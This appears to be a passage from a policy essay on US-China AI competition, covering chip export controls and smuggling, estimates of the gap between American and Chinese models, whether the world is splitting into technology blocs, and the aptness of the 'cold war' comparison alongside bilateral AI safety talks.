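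The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and the controls would not cover technology that companies had already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source exports would get simpler licensing. China would gain the legal means to hold back future models without giving up its current foreign customers. Officials had already discussed such limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, according to a July Reuters report cited by AsiaOne.

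AI services had begun to separate earlier. ChatGPT was never officially available in China, where companies must register public AI services with the state. OpenAI blocked Chinese software from accessing its models in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from using its services, wherever they were based.

### What still connects the two industries

Rented computing was a large legal connection between the two industries until the November rule. It is also hard to distinguish from smuggling, as the case of Megaspeed shows. The Singapore company lets Chinese customers use chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US authorities suspect it of also diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect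 access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

Estimates of smuggling are very rough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If the middle estimate is about right, the number smuggled in 2024 was not far below Kessler's limit for Huawei's output in 2025.

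People connect the two AI industries more strongly than chips do. MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's research arm on China, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that researchers who had taken their first degrees in China made up 38 per cent of the top group working at American institutions, while Americans made up 37 per cent. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025.

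Joint research is less common. Will Knight of *Wired* counted 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at the same conference in 2025, just under 3 per cent. But researchers can use each other's results without working together, and both countries publish a great deal.

American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, adapt it and keep their data on their own machines. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, which directs users' requests to many models, over the year to November 2025. OpenRouter has customers worldwide and may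 attract unusually price-conscious ones, so the share among American users could be quite different.

Knowledge moves in the other direction through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer needs access to the stronger model but no chips from its owner. American companies are now trying to prevent distillation.

### How far China is behind

The gap looks very different depending on how it is measured. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, they were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 145.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini, released nearly seven months earlier, scored 144.9.

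The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached a similar result for a newer model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, based on tests in April 2026, put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

Comparisons of model scores made the race look closer. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 per cent apart. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of about 3 per cent.

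When two models can both answer most of the questions in a test, their scores will be close even if one is much better at harder work. Shortly after the China Daily story, the testing company Artificial Analysis added more difficult software and research tasks to its index and kept more of the questions secret. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the new version. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth, down from fourth under the old version. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on these results, asks why American models are ahead again.

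The gap also varies by skill. In a British and American government test of cyberattack ability, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

In late 2026, Chinese models are probably best described as seven to nine months behind American ones. The upper figure comes from Ahmed (2026), who writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may grow to nine months. All these comparisons exclude unreleased models.

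### Whether the controls work

Supporters of the chip controls see the gap as a success. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the November rule "will help protect America's lead in the AI race".

The most persuasive evidence for this side comes from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking (4.2 × 10²⁴ operations), though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

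Critics of the controls can cite the same numbers. If Chinese companies stayed within seven months of the leaders on a fraction of the compute, the shortage may have made them more efficient without holding them back much. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead, and proposes combining narrower restrictions with more investment in American innovation.

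Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95 per cent to 50. He had a financial interest in selling chips to China, but his argument is sound, if incomplete. Chinese companies that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to accept inferior Huawei chips. Once they could no longer buy from Nvidia, Huawei gained customers, revenue and programmers who wrote software for its products.

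DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence of whether the controls work, though it is often cited as proof that they failed. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule and which the 2023 revision then banned. Chinese developers could also rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Nobody has yet seen what they can do under controls without these gaps.

China wanted its own chip industry well before 2022, so the controls cannot be the only cause of its push for self-reliance. In 2025 it also discouraged purchases of the H20 chip just as the United States was allowing them again, so more American sales might not have kept China dependent. Critics can reply that Beijing had learned from the earlier bans not to rely on an American supplier, which also fits the timing.

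The controls have probably slowed China's best developers by some months and given its chip-makers a protected market that may eventually make the controls useless. The value of a few months' lead depends on how the leading developers use it. 祁 suspects that American companies are pulling ahead again partly because they use their best models to develop the next ones. If that is right, a short lead in compute could grow into a longer one in capability before Chinese chips catch up.

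## Whether the world has split into two blocs, and whether "cold war" describes it

Thompson and Bremmer predicted that the division would extend beyond trade between the United States and China, with third countries locking themselves into either American or Chinese technology. By late 2026 this had not happened. The United States had a strong hold on the supply of advanced chips, but even its close partners were using Chinese AI models, Chinese phone networks or both.

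### What would count as a bloc

A group of countries would form a technology bloc if it met three conditions. Its members would buy nearly all their chips, networks and models from one power. Their systems would be incompatible with the other power's, so switching would mean replacing most of their technology. Their governments would also have formally agreed to keep the other power's technology out. A country that meets only the first condition can still change suppliers.

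The two sets of systems are only partly incompatible. Programs written with Nvidia's CUDA software do not run directly on Huawei's chips, and converting them takes skilled work. But developers can adapt a finished model to run on both companies' chips, as DeepSeek-V3 could from its release. Mobile networks follow a single worldwide 5G standard, so a phone works whether Ericsson or Huawei made the mast.

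### Who buys from whom

The United Arab Emirates has come closest to choosing a side. In December 2023 Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both sides and would phase out Chinese hardware. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, justified sending advanced chips there and to Saudi Arabia by citing the need "to win the AI race".

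For chips, the Emirates did roughly what Thompson and Bremmer expected. But in September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they built on Alibaba's Qwen and ran on American chips. Emirati phone companies also use Huawei equipment.

Malaysia buys from both sides more openly. American cloud companies and China's ByteDance have invested in data centres there. The country's first 5G network uses equipment from Sweden's Ericsson, while the operator of the second chose the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a national AI system based on Huawei chips, but withdrew the remarks a day later. That October Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that obliged it to match some American restrictions on imports from other countries. Two days later it and its neighbours signed an expanded free-trade agreement with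 China.

Southeast Asian governments hedged when deciding whether to let Huawei into their 5G networks, according to research cited by He and Heeks. None simply took a side, and how far each government hedged depended on how local leaders weighed economic gains against security.

South Korea is a harder case for Thompson and Bremmer's forecast because it is an American military ally. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 processors to South Korea's government and companies. But Samsung and SK Hynix, which make much of the world's advanced memory, have large factories in China. Seoul has also been reluctant to join American export controls against Chinese companies, as He and Heeks note.

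The South Korean president's chief AI adviser wants "sovereign AI", with the country building every layer itself, from chips to models that reflect its language and laws. He also wants to sell the result to countries wary of both powers. Some in the industry object that a state-led national model takes money from useful applications and favours big domestic firms, including the adviser's former employer, Naver. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver from its national model competition, partly because the company's entry used a component from Qwen. Complete independence seems difficult even for a country that makes its own memory chips.

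### What Washington and Beijing offer

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting "full-stack" AI. Groups of companies would offer chips, data centres, models, security and applications as a package, and the American government would support the best proposals with loans and diplomacy. A buyer that took the whole package would have little room for Chinese suppliers, so the programme could produce the lock-in that Thompson and Bremmer feared. But a buyer can also take the American chips and download a Chinese model.

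In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries meant to secure the supply of minerals, chips and computing. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the early members, and the United Arab Emirates and India joined in the following two months. This is a loose alignment, since the members signed a declaration rather than a treaty, and China remained the largest trading partner of several of them. Membership doesn't guarantee American trust either. Since November 2026, Singapore has been on the American list of places from which chips are likely to be diverted.

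China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation three days after Trump's export order, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. He presented it as a way for poorer countries to share in AI and warned against the technology being limited to a few countries and companies. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. Open models win users, but they are a poor way to build a bloc, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing later decides.

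Washington has also had trouble winning followers. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that the United States has pushed its allies away, and that countries are replacing American suppliers with local ones that may not be ready. Wider use of local suppliers would weaken both potential blocs.

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that there are several contests: for the best models, for compute, for influence over the technology other countries use, and for putting AI into robots, factories and weapons. This describes the pattern better than two closed spheres. A lead in one contest doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. By Kahl's figures, American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per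 cent. Yet the two countries' best models are already close on everyday jobs such as translation and routine code.

Kahl thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with American firms ahead in advanced services and Chinese firms spreading cheaper technology and building AI into machines. He also fears that selling China powerful chips could deepen the division by helping Chinese companies compete abroad, whereas Thompson and Bremmer expected closer ties to prevent a division. On Kahl's account, the division is more between layers of technology than between countries, which fits the Emirates well.

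### How far the Cold War comparison goes

The term "cold war" fits in some respects. Both governments treat AI as a matter of national security. In its 2023 strategy, which He and Heeks quote, the US Defense Department seeks "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and the Chinese army is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". The two governments also compete for influence in third countries. The contest has an ideological side too, since some American writers describe it as a second cold war between democracies and autocracies.

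The ideological divide between the United States and China is easy to overstate. China sells electronics, whereas Soviet leaders had a rival economic system to export. Xi and Trump also get on well. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two held hands and hugged briefly when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and that Trump praised their "very special relationship".

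The comparison fails most clearly on trade. American trade in goods with the Soviet Union never went much above $5 billion a year. With China it was about $580 billion in 2024, and still more than $400 billion in 2025 after Trump's new tariffs. The two governments have since proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That aim leaves room for strict controls on chips, but it would have made little sense for the Soviet Union, because the two economies had so few ties to cut.

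Private companies also have a larger part in AI than they had in the nuclear contest. They develop the leading models, own most of the data centres and lobby for permission to sell to the other side. They also publish some of their best work, which neither superpower did with its working bomb designs, so an American firm can run its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen.

Several writers object to the related phrase "arms race" on similar grounds. In a New America essay summarised by HSToday, Justin Sherman argued that the phrase presents AI as a contest in which one country gains enormously and the other loses everything. He thought this ignored how much the two countries' AI sectors depended on each other and treated many different technologies as one. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, ask what the two countries are supposed to be racing towards. Progress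 in a missile race can be measured by counting warheads, but machine learning is a collection of methods for everything from recognising objects to composing music.

Pascal and Hwang still wanted the United States to lead in AI, including its military uses. They expected AI to bring only gradual improvements to drones and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. Their question about the finishing line is still a good one, but their forecast now looks too modest. By November 2026 Bessent was warning of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using against computer networks.

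### The case for the phrase and the case against it

He and Heeks studied how scholars and policy writers use "AI cold war". They searched Google Scholar and Web of Science for the phrase, checked headlines and then contents, and discarded works on other subjects, such as business management or Russia's rivalry with the West. That left 62 publications up to 2024. They added policy documents from government agencies, commissions and think tanks, selected by importance.

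They grouped the arguments by theme and judged their strengths and weaknesses. This method shows what people argue but not how many experts agree. A search for the exact phrase will also miss analysts who think the rivalry is dangerous but never use those words.

One argument for calling the rivalry a cold war is that most AI has both civilian and military uses. AI is harder for a government to control than a missile factory because it is in ordinary products and spreads as software. Nobody knows all its future uses, and both countries are spending heavily on military AI. On this view, officials who treat AI as a security issue have good reason to do so.

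He and Heeks found three main criticisms of this view. One is that people exaggerate the Chinese threat. The critics' evidence includes a count of notable models, 61 American and 15 Chinese, and a 2024 index of government readiness for AI that ranked the United States first and China 23rd. Americans have exaggerated a rival's strength before, as with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which turned out not to exist. But this criticism has since lost force. China produces the world's second-best models despite ranking 23rd, so the index evidently measures something other than what worries American officials. The American lead of seven to nine months is real but not very reassuring.

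Another criticism is that technology companies and defence contractors can use the phrase to argue for public money and against regulation. He and Heeks report a complaint that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned Washington about China while pursuing investments in the Chinese AI industry. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of New America describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

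This argument is persuasive about lobbying, but it doesn't settle whether the threat exists, because a company can profit from a true warning. The race with China also serves competing interests, since politicians cite it to justify blocking chip exports and David Sacks cited it to justify allowing them. Transformer accepts that some people who promote the race story sincerely believe it and have legitimate concerns.

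The remaining criticism is that the phrase may do harm. It can encourage each country to put more of its AI into weapons because the other is doing so, and it can make life harder for researchers with ties to both countries. He and Heeks mention the China Initiative, an American programme of investigations into Chinese espionage that critics accused of racial profiling. Some Chinese-American scientists were frightened enough to consider leaving the country or to stop applying for federal grants. If they leave, the United States loses some of the people its lead depends on.

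Talk of two superpowers can also obscure the role of everyone else. He and Heeks cite older figures from Bryson and Malikova in which the European Union matched China in patents held by companies. Bryson and Malikova accept that genuine security concerns lie behind some claims of an AI cold war, but find insufficient evidence of an extreme division into two. They are probably right on both points. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* similarly calls the risks genuine but doubts the strategy Washington has built on them.

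### Whether a warning can help to cause what it warns of

Warning of a cold war can in principle help cause one. If officials in one country read that a cold war is coming, they may stockpile chips and restrict exports as a precaution. Officials in the other country may take this as proof of hostile intentions and do the same, making the warning appear correct. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, several writers worry that the race story matters less for its accuracy than for its potential to become self-fulfilling. One contributor, the historian Lawrence Freedman, adds that domestic pressures can trap states in such contests as much as any real need abroad.

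The process may work differently in the two countries. He and Heeks cite an argument that China's central government presents AI as a security issue to mobilise local governments, companies and the public, and that American talk about security reinforces this. Chinese officials also spread the phrase "cold war" when they condemn American controls as "cold war mentality".

All this is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Relations were already deteriorating before October 2018, and bad relations produce both alarming articles and export controls, so both would increase even if no official read the articles. When the Commerce Department restricted chips in 2022, it cited weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses, all of which could have worried it without any thought of a cold war.

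Records of how officials made their decisions would be better evidence. Internal papers showing that officials switched to a harsher policy because they had accepted the cold war comparison would be strong evidence. So would Chinese papers that gave American rhetoric, as distinct from American actions, as a reason for a new programme. Researchers could also run an experiment in which two groups of officials read the same facts about Chinese AI, one with the words "cold war" and one without, and then choose between policies. That would show whether the words change officials' opinions, but not whether they influenced the policies governments actually adopted.

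A warning can also have the opposite effect. If it frightens governments into talking, it may prevent the conflict, and the people who gave it will look mistaken. Nothing in the public record shows that the *Wired* article had either effect.

### The advice to cooperate

Thompson and Bremmer's advice covers several kinds of cooperation that carry very different risks. Officials can discuss dangers, researchers can work together, and companies can build on each other's hardware and software. Since 2018 the two governments have expanded official talks but made it harder for researchers and companies to cooperate.

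American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

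The next meeting was in September, as part of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups might stop disputes from escalating. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

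Bessent's plans for the dialogue went somewhat further, as he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Then in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "major" military actions. A drone that picks its own target might violate the broader promise but not the narrower one. Compliance would also be hard to check, because an officer who approves every suggestion from a machine within two seconds would still count as human involvement.

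These are modest results, and they did not slow the chip controls. The American restriction on remote access took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the improvement in relations.

The argument against going further is that openness would have given China military capability. In 2019 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, held a hearing on the question. He and Heeks quote the commission's conclusion that academic and business partnerships "could aid China's military development". China's policy of military-civil fusion makes this more likely because it is meant to move technology between civilian and military users.

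Some evidence supports the concern. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published AI papers with colleagues from a Chinese military university. Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched Chinese military purchasing records from 2020 and could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. So the relatively open trade of that period supplied the Chinese military, and Thompson's closer "tech stacks" would presumably have supplied it more.

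It is less certain how much difference this made. A smuggler could carry ninety-seven chips, so export controls would struggle to stop purchases of that size, though they can do more against bulk orders. China can also use published work without any partnership. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some from the army's academy, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Ending joint research would not have prevented that, and the United States would have lost some Chinese talent.

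The argument about military capability is therefore strong as a case against integrated hardware, weaker against joint research and weakest against talks on accidents and testing. Even talks carry some risk, since the other side can learn what is possible from a good test for dangerous abilities. But the former officials in Chow's report think Washington gains too, by learning about Chinese advances and vulnerabilities.

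China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). As stated, his proposal is close to what Thompson and Bremmer recommended. It does not require the closer technological ties that Thompson also wanted. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963 and later negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while sharing almost no technology. Pascal and Hwang had those arms control talks in mind when they proposed discussions on AI in nuclear command, and the new channel for AI incidents follows the same model.
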